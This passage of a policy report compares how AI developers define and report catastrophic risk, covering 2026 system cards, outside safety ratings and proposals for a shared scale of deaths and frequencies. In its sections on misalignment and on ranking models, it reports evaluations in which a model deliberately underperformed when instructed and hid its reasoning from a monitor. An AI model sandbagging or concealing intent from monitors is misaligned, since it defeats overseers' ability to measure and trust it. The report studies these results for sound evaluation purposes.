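The number *a* determines how quickly disasters become rarer as they get larger. Raising the threshold from 50 deaths to 1,000 multiplies it by 20. The probability of reaching it then falls by a factor of about 4.5 (the square root of 20) if *a* is 0.5, 20 if *a* is 1, and 400 (20 squared) if *a* is 2.

| Value of *a* | Chance of more than 50 deaths | Chance of more than 1,000 deaths |
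|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 0.22% |
| 1 | 1% | 0.05% |
| 2 | 1% | 0.0025% |

If *a* is 1, a company that used a threshold of 50 deaths would correctly report a 1 per cent risk from this model, and a company that used 1,000 would correctly report 0.05 per cent.

A reader can't convert one figure into the other without knowing *a*. If a company reports a 0.05 per cent chance of more than 1,000 deaths, the chance of more than 50 could be 0.22 per cent, 1 per cent or 20 per cent, depending on which of the three values of *a* is correct, and few people would call 20 per cent a low risk.

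The value of *a* probably also varies with the kind of harm. A toxic gas stops killing once it disperses, so enormous death tolls should be rare and *a* fairly high. A contagious disease can keep spreading, which makes *a* lower. Each category would therefore need its own conversion. AI has not caused enough disasters for anyone to estimate *a* from them, and a new model could change it, for instance by helping attackers choose a more contagious agent. Real harms also may not follow this curve, in which case a value of *a* that is correct at one point would give wrong answers elsewhere.

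The choice of threshold can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A has a 1 per cent chance of causing more than 50 deaths, with *a* equal to 2, and model B has a 0.5 per cent chance, with *a* equal to 0.5. At a threshold of 50 deaths, A is twice as risky as B. At 1,000 deaths, the chance is 0.0025 per cent for A and 0.11 per cent for B, so B is about 45 times as risky. The ranking reverses at about 80 deaths, between California's threshold and the one New York first passed.

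This reversal requires the two models to have different values of *a*. If both were dangerous only because they could help with the same nerve agent, their values of *a* might well be similar, and the model that was riskier at 50 deaths would also be riskier at 1,000.

Companies mostly describe risk in words, which adds another uncertainty. In its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic called the overall risk "very low but not negligible". One reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 10,000. A reader also needs to know whether the risk is for one year or for as long as the model is in use.

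### The 2026 system cards

A system card is a developer's report on a new model's abilities and safety. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July, and OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September. The companies assess several of the same risks, but a reader can compare only some of their statements.

| Risk | Statements a reader can compare, at least roughly | Statements a reader can't compare |
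|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Whether a model can help a novice with a known agent; scores on the same test | Whether the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Cyberattacks | Results on public tests, if both companies run them in the same way | OpenAI's Critical rating, because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold |
| Automated AI research | Results on the same research tasks | Whether a model is below each company's own threshold |
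| Misalignment | Behaviour in the same test environment | "Very low" risk and "better aligned" |

OpenAI treats Astra as High but not Critical for biological and chemical weapons. It based the High rating partly on four tests of laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, using human expert performance as a guide. Astra exceeded it on three. The comparison did not directly use a severity figure, so another company could repeat the tests however it defined "catastrophic".

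Even the same test can give different results, depending on how refusals are scored. On one set of 60 questions, Astra answered 63 per cent correctly, below the experts' 80 per cent. OpenAI then counted refusals as correct, because a model trained to refuse may be able to answer questions it declines, and the score rose to 90 per cent. Leaving refusals out would have given about 86 per cent. A company that reported only the first figure would have placed Astra below the experts rather than above them.

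Outside testers can make results easier to compare by applying one method to many models. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, gave an early version of Astra a virology test and recorded 57.8 per cent, its highest score so far. OpenAI reports 55.8 per cent on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63.1 per cent with refusals counted as correct. Two results from SecureBio are therefore a better basis for comparing Astra with a Claude model than one result from each developer.

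OpenAI rates Astra Critical for cyberattacks. Anthropic's voluntary policy has no corresponding level, so Opus 5's lack of a Critical rating is not evidence that it is safer than Astra. Other evidence suggests that Opus 5 may be less capable in this area than Anthropic's best models. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, the model falls short in offensive cyber work and biological threats, partly because Anthropic avoided relevant training.

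OpenAI explains that the Critical level concerns attacks on "hardened" systems, a word that causes the same kind of difficulty as "significant" does in biology. OpenAI's experts watched Astra break into a widely used web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours against a version that lacked some protections, and after another 12 hours against the official release. In tests by the security company Irregular, Astra solved 86 of 226 other challenges, compared with 34 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The two groups of testers may have used different targets or defined "hardened" differently.

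The card is also unclear about how much harm OpenAI was trying to prevent. One of its "catastrophic-risk scenarios" is an intrusion into international financial systems with "multibillion-dollar consequences". A $5 billion loss would fit that description, but the Preparedness Framework's financial threshold is $100 billion even on its lowest reading. The scenario is closer to the $1 billion in OpenAI's governance framework. OpenAI's leadership judged the safeguards "sufficient" for a public launch, but a reader can't tell which level of harm that judgement refers to.

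**Automated research.** Both companies assess whether a model could greatly speed up the development of AI. OpenAI placed Astra below its High threshold, although Astra solved 78 per cent of 41 real problems from the company's own research, each of which had taken experienced staff hours or days. Anthropic concluded in May that Claude Opus 4.8 had not crossed its threshold for automated research because it fell short of very good human researchers. "Below the threshold" means different things at the two companies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that one of Anthropic's concerns is research fast enough to upset the global balance of power, while one of OpenAI's thresholds requires a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Neither is an amount of harm. The companies could compare their models by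 running both on the same research problems, but OpenAI's 41 come from its internal work.

Anthropic assessed an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, as posing "very low alignment risk", and found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour. Anthropic's claim is about risk, while OpenAI's is about how often a model behaves badly compared with its predecessor. Together, they don't show whether Astra or Opus 5 is better aligned. If Sol was much worse than Fable 5, for example, Astra could be a great improvement on Sol and still be worse than Opus 5.

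OpenAI grades these flags by severity, which here means how serious a model's action was in a coding task, not harm on the scale of thousands of deaths. It also found that Astra is better than Sol at hiding its intentions from monitors when testers tell it to. A low rate of flags is therefore weaker evidence for Astra than it would have been for Sol, which makes comparison with another company's model even harder.

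### What outside raters compare

Several groups outside the companies score their safety policies, which could provide a common scale for comparing them. In the most detailed study, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how companies identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. Overall scores ranged from 34 per cent for Anthropic to 8 per cent for the Canadian company Cohere, with a median of 18 per cent. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the 12 frameworks would score 51 per cent.

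Part of the study concerns risk tolerance, the most risk a company is willing to accept. Stelling and colleagues check whether each company states its tolerance in words or figures, whether it combines the severity of harm with its probability, and whether it sought outside advice or public input when setting the tolerance. Meta scored highest on this part with 22 per cent, followed by OpenAI with 16 per cent and xAI with 13 per cent. Anthropic, which scored highest overall, was not among these three. No company expressed its tolerance as severity multiplied by probability. OpenAI earned 10 per cent on that criterion for putting figures on severe harm without giving a probability.

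The scores reflect whether a definition exists and how specific it is, not how much harm it allows. xAI's policy, which sets its threshold for misuse at more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, scored 50 per cent for stating a tolerance in words or scenarios. OpenAI scored at least as well on the same criterion, although its threshold is at least ten times as high in casualties and a hundred times as high in dollars. Meta scored 75 per cent without giving a casualty figure, because it described the outcomes it wants to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud.

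Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit, noting that a company could score well for having capability thresholds even if it set them too high to catch dangerous abilities. Their approach suits their purpose of finding out whether outsiders can hold a company to its policy. A clear threshold of 5,000 deaths is easier to enforce than a vague promise to prevent severe harm, even though it may allow more harm. But a high score does not necessarily mean that a company tolerates little risk.

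The scores are also not fully reliable as a ranking of the policies, and small gaps between companies mean little. The study rated version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which the company has since replaced. It discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24 per cent. It is also inconsistent about the highest score for risk analysis, which is Meta's 30 per cent in the text but OpenAI's 28 per cent in the table.

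The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on risks from AI, publishes the AI Safety Index. The index has 33 indicators in six areas and covers many safety practices besides written policies, according to Stelling and colleagues. It rates Google DeepMind above Meta, whereas Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework makes more explicit commitments about modelling and monitoring risk. Another rating, AI Lab Watch, gives Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5 per cent. The ratings differ because they measure different aspects of a company's conduct. A broad index can show which company publishes more safety research or evaluates its models more openly, but it does not show how one company's definition of "severe" compares with another's.

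To judge a claim about harm, reviewers first have to settle what the claim means. The team that reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case had to write its own definition of severe harm before it could look for counter-examples.

### Ranking what models can do

An evaluator can rank models by ability without a definition of severe harm, but must give each model the same test, tools and time, and apply the same rule for refusals. Current assessments support this kind of comparison best, particularly when one outside group tests models from several companies.

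The models must also perform as well as they can. OpenAI describes its own results as a lower bound, because better tools or further training might bring out more ability. A model might also underperform on purpose. Astra's accuracy on a set of questions about dangerous knowledge fell from 84.8 to 68.9 per cent when OpenAI instructed it to underperform. When the instructions also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11 per cent of its deliberate errors, but nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI did not find that Astra deliberately underperforms in ordinary tests without being told to, but an evaluator who ranks models by score has to rule this out.

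A ranking also applies only to the ability tested. Astra had the highest virology score that SecureBio had seen, but on SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens it scored 65.9 per cent, slightly below Sol's 66.5 per cent. To rank models by overall biological danger, an evaluator would have to decide which ability matters more to an attacker, which depends on the threat model and so perhaps on the size of attack considered.

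### Ranking the risk that remains

Two versions of the same model can have the same abilities but pose very different risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model released in two forms. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity. A test of the underlying model would give the same result for both, so ranking them by ability can't show which release is more dangerous. That depends on how well the safeguards work and who has access to each version.

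Ranking residual risk therefore requires estimates of how likely, after safeguards, the same amount of harm is over the same period. Companies do not publish these estimates. Anthropic explains in one of its risk reports that its system cards focus on dangerous abilities and that the report goes further, but its voluntary policy still gives no figure for catastrophic harm.

Measures of safeguards only partly help in comparing assessments. SecureBio found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9 per cent of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2 per cent for Sol. This is good evidence that Astra's safeguards are better, but it does not show that the remaining risk is lower. Astra may give more useful help with the 17.1 per cent of requests it does not refuse, and an attacker can try many times. None of the 12 frameworks that Stelling and colleagues studied set a measurable standard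 for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for attempts to get around them.

A comparison can sometimes avoid these problems. If one model is no better than another at anything dangerous, has safeguards at least as strong and reaches no more people, it should pose no more risk at any severity threshold. Anthropic uses a similar argument when it compares Opus 5 with Fable 5, which it describes as at least as capable overall. The argument is weaker if there are exceptions, since a model could be worse at most tasks but better at the one an attacker needs. It also shows only that Opus 5 is no riskier than Fable 5, so if Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5's risk, it would probably be wrong about Opus 5's too.

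This argument will rarely work between companies, because one company's model will usually be better than another's at some dangerous tasks and worse at others. A reader would then need actual probabilities. If the simple curve described earlier held, each company could estimate the risk at two levels of harm, and readers could calculate it at other levels. For example, a 1 per cent chance of more than 50 deaths and a 0.1 per cent chance of more than 1,000 would imply that *a* is about 0.77, and that the chance of more than 500 is about 0.17 per cent. The result would be only as accurate as the two estimates.

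### Adding risk across developers

A government may care more about the combined risk from all models than about which model is riskiest. Suppose 12 developers each report a 0.5 per cent chance that their models will contribute to an incident with more than 50 deaths this year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one such incident is 1 − 0.995^12, or nearly 6 per cent. That total might be more than the public would accept, even though each developer could honestly call its own risk low.

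This calculation works only if all 12 use the same threshold. If six of them report the chance of more than 50 deaths and the other six report the chance of more than 1,000, the sum is not the probability of either event.

Assessments also have to use the same baseline, and companies' current policies on this could make the total badly wrong. Suppose the chance of a certain attack is 1 per cent without AI. Two companies release equally capable models, and either one would raise the chance to 3 per cent. An attacker needs only one model, so the second adds no risk and the true increase is 2 percentage points.

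| What each company compares its model with | Increase each company reports | Total | True increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| A world without either model | 2 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| A world that already has the other model | 0 points | 0 points | 2 points |

When two developers' models pose the same danger, adding their assessments together counts it twice if each covers the full risk, and misses it if each covers only the risk its model adds to the other's. Stelling and colleagues found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 policies both had clauses allowing the companies to judge safeguards partly by what competitors were doing. Anthropic reasoned that if a rival had already released a model with a dangerous ability and without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would be small. Getting the right total requires estimating the risk from all the models together,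 which no single developer has the information to do.

Another approach is to add up the average number of deaths expected from each model. These averages don't require a severity threshold, but they depend on every possible death toll, including the very largest. A 1 per cent yearly chance of more than 50 deaths corresponds to an average of about one death a year from such incidents if *a* is 2, and about ten if *a* is 1. If *a* is 0.5, the average is about 12,600, even with the worst possible incident capped at 8 billion deaths. Almost all of the 12,600 comes from disasters far larger than any in the historical record, so the total for the whole industry would depend mainly on the part of the estimate for which developers have the least evidence.

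## Severity scales in other fields and proposals for a shared one

Emergency planners and safety regulators also have to compare harms of very different sizes, and they rarely use a single threshold. Some sort harms into levels of severity, while others limit how often events may occur based on how many people they would kill. Researchers have proposed that AI developers adopt similar frequency limits.

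### Britain's five bands

The British government assesses the most serious risks facing the country, from heatwaves to terrorist attacks, and publishes much of the result in its *National Risk Register* (2025). The register scores the impact of each risk from 1 to 5 and gives example figures for each level. The last column of the table divides each level's lowest cost by its lowest number of deaths.

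| Level | Deaths | Economic cost | Cost per death at the bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, minor | 1–8 | Millions of pounds | £1 million |
| 2, limited | 9–40 | Tens of millions | £1.1 million |
| 3, moderate | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions | £2.4 million |
| 4, significant | 201–1,000 | Billions | £5 million |
| 5, catastrophic | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions | £10 million |

California's threshold for a catastrophe, 51 deaths or $1 billion in damage, falls in Britain's middle band, "moderate", on both measures. That band covers 41 to 200 deaths or losses of hundreds of millions of pounds. OpenAI's threshold of "thousands" of casualties begins roughly where Britain's top band does, but its financial threshold is several times higher than that band's.

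The government published the *National Risk Register 2026* on 14 July 2026. The bands don't seem to have changed, since Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* gives the same upper limit of 200 deaths for a "moderate" event, such as a cyberattack that takes a water company several months to recover from.

The bands for deaths grow about fivefold at each step and the bands for cost grow tenfold, so the implied cost per death rises tenfold from the bottom of the scale to the top. As with the American definitions, this probably results from choosing round numbers. The implied cost at the top is £10 million per death, which is closer to California's $20 million than to OpenAI's $100 million.

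The British scale gives injuries less weight than deaths. Its top band starts at 1,000 deaths but 2,000 casualties, and the government counts illness and mental health effects as casualties. An accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would be "limited" by the British casualty figures, but it could meet California's definition of catastrophic.

These figures are only examples. The government rates seven kinds of impact, including disruption of essential services, environmental damage and public outrage, and combines the ratings into one score. An attack that killed 30 people and cut off a region's electricity could therefore rank above "limited".

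The 2025 register also has separate entries for smaller, medium and larger attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, rated "limited", "moderate" and "catastrophic" respectively. The government put the chance of a smaller attack at 5 to 25 per cent over two years, and gave the same range for a medium one. A single rating for all such attacks would not have shown whether the government was worried about a common small attack or a rare enormous one. Readers of AI developers' reports usually cannot make this distinction.

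### What "catastrophic" is for

The meaning of "catastrophic" depends largely on the purpose of the scale. The British government uses its risk register to plan for national emergencies, and includes only risks that would have a substantial national impact. It needs to distinguish a disaster that kills 100 people from one that kills 10,000 because the second requires far more hospital beds and emergency workers.

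Researchers who study threats to humanity as a whole set the threshold much higher. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) defines catastrophic risk as widespread and significant harm, "such as several million fatalities" or severe disruption of the global order. On that definition, a chemical attack that killed 5,000 people would not be catastrophic unless it also severely disrupted the global order.

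A low threshold suits SB 53 because the law mostly requires planning and disclosure. Writing a plan to address the risk of an attack that might kill 60 people is a small burden for a large developer. Lawmakers who wanted to ban models outright might reasonably choose a higher threshold.

None of these thresholds is wrong for its own purpose, but the word can mislead anyone who carries it from one document to another.

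### Limits on frequency

A regulator that licenses a chemical plant must decide how often it will tolerate an accident of a given size. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call such a limit a risk threshold. It pairs a severity with a likelihood, for example 1,000 deaths with a 1 in 100,000 chance per year. Many regulators set one limit for "individual risk", the chance that a particular person dies, and another for "societal risk", the chance that one event kills a group of people.

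Regulators can set limits on societal risk using an F/N diagram, a graph that plots the yearly frequency, F, of events that kill at least N people against N. The limit line slopes downward because regulators tolerate large disasters less often than small ones. Engineers plot a plant's estimated frequencies on the same graph, and the plant exceeds the limit wherever its curve rises above the line. A plant can therefore meet the limit for small accidents but exceed it for large ones.

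In 1991, Britain's Health and Safety Executive set the most it would tolerate for events with 1,000 or more deaths at 1 in 10,000 a year. It later lowered this to 1 in 100,000, according to Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Scaling*, who draw on a 2016 survey of such limits. The simplest line reduces the frequency in proportion to the deaths, so that ten times as many deaths must be ten times as rare. Extending the later British limit in this way gives:

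| Deaths in one event | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 a year |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million a year |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 100 million a year |

In every row, the deaths multiplied by the frequency come to 0.01 a year. A regulator might choose a steeper line if it thinks one disaster that kills 1,000 people is worse than 1,000 accidents that kill one person each, since a disaster can also destroy a community. If events with ten times as many deaths had to be 100 times as rare, the limit for a million deaths would be 1 in 100 billion a year.

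These limits vary widely between countries. The strictest that Anderson-Samways and colleagues mention for 1,000 deaths is the Czech Republic's limit for hazardous facilities, 1 in 10 billion a year, which is a million times stricter than the British limit of 1991. A government setting a limit for AI disasters therefore has no settled figure to copy. For individual risk, however, Koessler and colleagues found that many regulators use the same figure of 1 in 1 million a year.

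A shared scale would also have to specify what its probability limit applies to. American aviation regulators say that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In a fleet that flew 50 million hours a year, one kind of failure at that limit would occur about once every 20 years. AI has no obvious equivalent of a flight-hour. If the limit were 1 in 100,000 a year for each model, 100 models with independent risks could have a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000 a year.

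Car makers use a method that relies less on precise probabilities. They judge how critical a possible fault is by how severe it would be, how often people would be exposed to it and how easily someone could control it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* applies this method to Gemini 2.5 Pro. The reviewers rated severity high because Google DeepMind's own concern was severe harm. They said exposure could also be high if Google used the model in products such as Search and Android, and that it was uncertain whether people could control a failure. They concluded that the model needed very rigorous engineering. The method can show how much care a system needs, but not whether a particular risk is small enough to accept.

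### Proposals for AI developers

Anderson-Samways and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, proposed absolute risk thresholds for AI in March 2024 in response to Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy. That policy tentatively set the threshold for its fourth safety level, ASL-4, at the point where AI has become the main source of risk in an area such as biological weapons.

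They read this as allowing AI to add as much risk as already existed without it. They cite an estimate that, even without AI, the chance of a biological attack killing more than 1,000 people is over 1 per cent a year. On that reading, Anthropic's threshold was about 100 times higher than the most tolerant limit in the survey.

A relative threshold also changes with the level of risk that exists without AI. If advances in biotechnology raised that risk to 10 per cent a year, AI would have to add another 10 percentage points before a model reached ASL-4. Because estimates of the existing risk vary, a less scrupulous company could choose whichever one suited it.

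Under their alternative, a developer would estimate how much its model adds to the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people. It would make separate estimates for biological misuse, cyber misuse and other dangers. They tentatively suggest placing ASL-4 within the range of maximum limits in other industries, and ASL-3 at a hundredth of the figure the company chooses. Events with 10,000, 100,000 and 1 million deaths would have proportionally lower limits. Companies would also tell the government when a model crossed a threshold.

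These thresholds apply to a model before the developer adds safeguards. This makes them much stricter than they may appear, because engineers normally count a chemical plant's valves and alarms when they estimate its risk. A model that exceeded the ASL-4 figure would need stronger safeguards, but the developer could still release it if those safeguards worked. To allow a comparison with the plant, a company would therefore also need to publish an estimate of its model's risk with safeguards.

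Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, would give risk thresholds a less direct role. They recommend that a company first decide how much risk is acceptable. For example, it might rule that a model must not raise the chance of a given amount of criminal damage by more than a set number of percentage points. The company would then map how a model could cause that damage and work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Those abilities would become its capability thresholds, and evaluators would test for them as they do now.

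A weakness of OpenAI's frameworks is that readers can't see how the capability tiers follow from either severity threshold. A company that followed Koessler and colleagues' method could show this. It could also check that its thresholds for cyberattacks and biological weapons allow similar amounts of risk, which is hard when the cyber threshold describes breaking into hardened systems and the biological one describes helping a novice.

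Any such threshold needs a precise scope. Koessler and colleagues suggest 12 months as a convenient period, but point out that a biological weapon may take years to develop and so could fall outside it. The number of scenarios also matters, because an AI company that split one category into four and kept the same limit for each would quadruple the risk it allowed. American space regulators used to allow a risk of 30 in a million from each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic gas and blast. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, which left the total about the same.

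Chin's 2025 study maps how a harm would happen, from a model's ability, through an event such as the release of a biological agent, to injuries and deaths. It covers environmental and geopolitical dangers as well as weapons and loss of control. A developer using this method would report these steps and where someone could interrupt them, without giving each step a probability. Chin observes that AI risk management emphasizes quantitative models less than some other fields do.

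Dividing a scenario into stages can help in estimating its probability. Koessler and colleagues suggest asking different experts about separate stages of a biological attack: having the idea, acquiring the agent, growing more of it, preparing it and releasing it. If a group has a 50 per cent chance of getting through each of the five stages, and an AI model raises each chance to 60 per cent, the chance of completing all five rises from about 3 per cent to nearly 8 per cent. An expert who looked at only one stage might call the model's help modest, even though it made the group about two and a half times as likely to succeed.

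### A report with three probabilities

Developers' reports could follow a simple format based on the graph of frequency against deaths. A developer would give the yearly chance that its model contributes to a single event that kills more than 50 people, with separate figures for more than 1,000 and more than 1 million, instead of stating that catastrophic risk is low.

In an invented example, a developer makes these estimates for one model with its safeguards in place. The last column repeats the limits extended from the British figure.

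| Deaths in one event | Chemical attack | Biological attack | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 50 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| More than 1,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| More than 1 million | No plausible route | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 100 million |

The chemical risk is five times the limit at 50 deaths but a tenth of the limit at 1,000. The biological risk is acceptable at 50 deaths, twice the limit at 1,000 and 100 times the limit at 1 million.

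If the developer reported only the chance of more than 50 deaths, chemical attacks would account for about nine-tenths of that chance, and its managers might spend most of their effort on blocking questions about nerve agents. If it reported only the chance of more than 1,000 deaths, biological attacks would account for almost all of it, and a reader would not see the chemical risk. With all three numbers, a reader can see that the model needs better safeguards against both kinds of attack, for different reasons.

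The format also lets readers compare reports from companies that define "catastrophic" differently. One company could keep using the word for 51 deaths and another for millions, as long as both published the same three probabilities for the same period and against the same baseline. Readers would no longer have to guess how quickly the risk falls as the death toll rises, as they must when each company reports at a different threshold.

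### California's figures as the lowest step

The thresholds in California's SB 53 are the obvious starting point for a common scale. New York and Illinois have adopted them, OpenAI repeats them in its governance framework, and Anthropic has recommended a definition in line with California's. Large developers already have to assess risks above these thresholds, so reporting the probability of harm above them would add less work than reporting it for a new threshold.

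They would work less well as the only threshold. California's legislature gave no recorded reason for choosing 50. More importantly, a yes-or-no test treats an attack with 51 victims the same as a pandemic with 5 million. A company that judged itself by this test alone could do well by preventing many small attacks while neglecting the most harmful one.

SB 53 also sets a threshold only for severity, the horizontal axis of the regulators' graph. It doesn't set one for likelihood, the vertical axis, because it doesn't define how likely a "material" risk must be.

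These weaknesses matter much less if 50 deaths is the first of several steps. The next step could be 1,000 deaths, where Britain's top band begins. If lawmakers kept California's ratio of $20 million per casualty, the matching financial threshold would be $20 billion. That falls within the ranges that the British government ("tens of billions" of pounds) and the Frontier Model Forum ("tens of billions of dollars") already use for a very large disaster, so this step is easier to defend than most.

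The third step, at 1 million deaths, would capture the dangers that Chin and Anthropic's voluntary policy emphasize. At the same ratio, it would correspond to $20 trillion, a loss that only a global disaster could cause. A company might have nothing to report at this step for most kinds of harm, but outsiders could challenge even a claim of "no plausible route."

A scale built this way would inherit the single-incident rule, so developers would need to report the expected yearly total of smaller harms separately. Koessler and colleagues see a case for treating single large events differently, arguing that strict limits on the makers of general-purpose models are most justified where one event does large-scale harm and no company further along the chain could be held responsible. By contrast, a bank could be held responsible for fraud committed through its chatbot.

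### Whether the numbers would mean anything

Koessler and colleagues consider unreliable estimates the main obstacle to risk thresholds. There is a lack of past disasters to learn from, and the necessary information is split between developers, who know what their models can do, and governments, which know more about terrorists' plans and the weak points in public services. For now, Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them.

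A rough estimate can still be enough when it is far from the limit. Suppose the invented developer's figures could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. The chance of a biological attack with more than a million deaths would then lie between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million, and even the lower figure is ten times the limit. At 1,000 deaths, the range would include the limit, so the developer could not tell whether the risk was below it. Publishing ranges instead of single figures would show this difference.

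The British register is a partial model for handling such uncertainty. The government sorts likelihoods into bands, each about five times as likely as the one below, and rates its confidence in every score. But the lowest band covers everything below 0.2 per cent. For a malicious attack, which the government assesses over two years, the top of that band is about 1 in 1,000 a year, or 100 times the limit for 1,000 deaths. The scale works well for deciding which emergencies to prepare for but is too coarse for deciding whether to permit a dangerous activity. AI developers would need finer bands at the bottom, where their evidence is weakest and they would often decline to give an estimate.

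Companies would also have a reason to produce low numbers. Koessler and colleagues warn that a company could exploit the uncertainty to get the result it wants and make it look rigorous. Their remedies include checks by regulators and using several outside experts, each of whom estimates only one stage of an attack and so has less control over the final figure. But verbal ratings have the same problem, since a company that wants to call its risk "low" can already do so without showing any calculation.

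### Legal exposure and confidential figures

A company's lawyers might well object to publishing an estimate that its product has a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping to kill more than 50 people. After an attack, victims could use the estimate to argue that the company had foreseen the danger and released the model anyway. A company that expected this might avoid making estimates at all, which would leave everyone less safe.

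California's law gives companies some protection, because its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk doesn't cover reasonable statements made in good faith. That exception wouldn't stop victims from suing under other laws. A legislature could also bar courts from treating a risk estimate as an admission of fault, so that companies aren't penalized for being candid. It would have to draft the rule carefully, because a company that knew of a large risk and ignored it should still be held responsible.

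Not every figure has to be public. Britain bases its risk register on a classified assessment. It groups the most sensitive risks and publishes only their average position, partly to protect national security and commercial information. An AI regulator could similarly receive each developer's exact estimates and publish broad bands or an industry total. The public would learn less about each company, but the regulator could compare them and notice if one company's estimates were suspiciously low.

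### Harms outside the count

Deaths and financial losses cannot capture every kind of harm. The British government's risk register also covers political harm. *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains that the government added a risk of interference in democracy to that edition, and the register's seven kinds of impact include effects on behaviour and the international order. An AI scale could also cover such harm by including a separate description of manipulation at each severity level. These descriptions would be harder to compare than casualty figures, but two companies using the same ones would at least be judging severity by the same criteria.

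Slow harms need different treatment from sudden emergencies. Britain finds estimates of probability and impact less useful for "chronic" risks, which gradually erode the economy, security or way of life, so it assesses them through a separate process. It lists the effects of AI among these risks, and also requires officials to consider how AI could make sudden emergencies worse. A scale for AI disasters could leave job losses and the gradual spread of misinformation to a similar process without implying that they matter less.

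### Who would choose the scale

Deciding how much risk is acceptable involves judgements about the value of a life, the interests of future generations and how cautious to be when evidence is poor. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate bodies to make these judgements, and that companies already make them implicitly whenever they release a model. Anderson-Samways and colleagues would also accept a common standard written by an industry body such as the Frontier Model Forum. Such a body could probably act sooner, but its members would be setting limits on their own products.

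Regulators in other fields have set risk limits in three main ways. They have looked at the risks people accept in everyday activities such as driving, copied limits from other industries, or weighed costs against benefits. Maritime regulators took the last approach, using aviation, which has a good safety record, to estimate how much benefit, measured by company revenue, should accompany each expected death. Koessler and colleagues point out that revenue would be a poor measure for AI because it may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery.

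These questions could take years to settle, but developers can adopt a shared scale for reporting before then. They can agree to publish the chance of more than 50, 1,000 and 1 million deaths without agreeing on what chance is acceptable at any of those points. Choosing the points still takes some judgement, since a scale that starts at 50 draws less attention to an attack that kills 40. But this is a much smaller judgement than setting a limit, and legislators in three American states have already made the first part of it.
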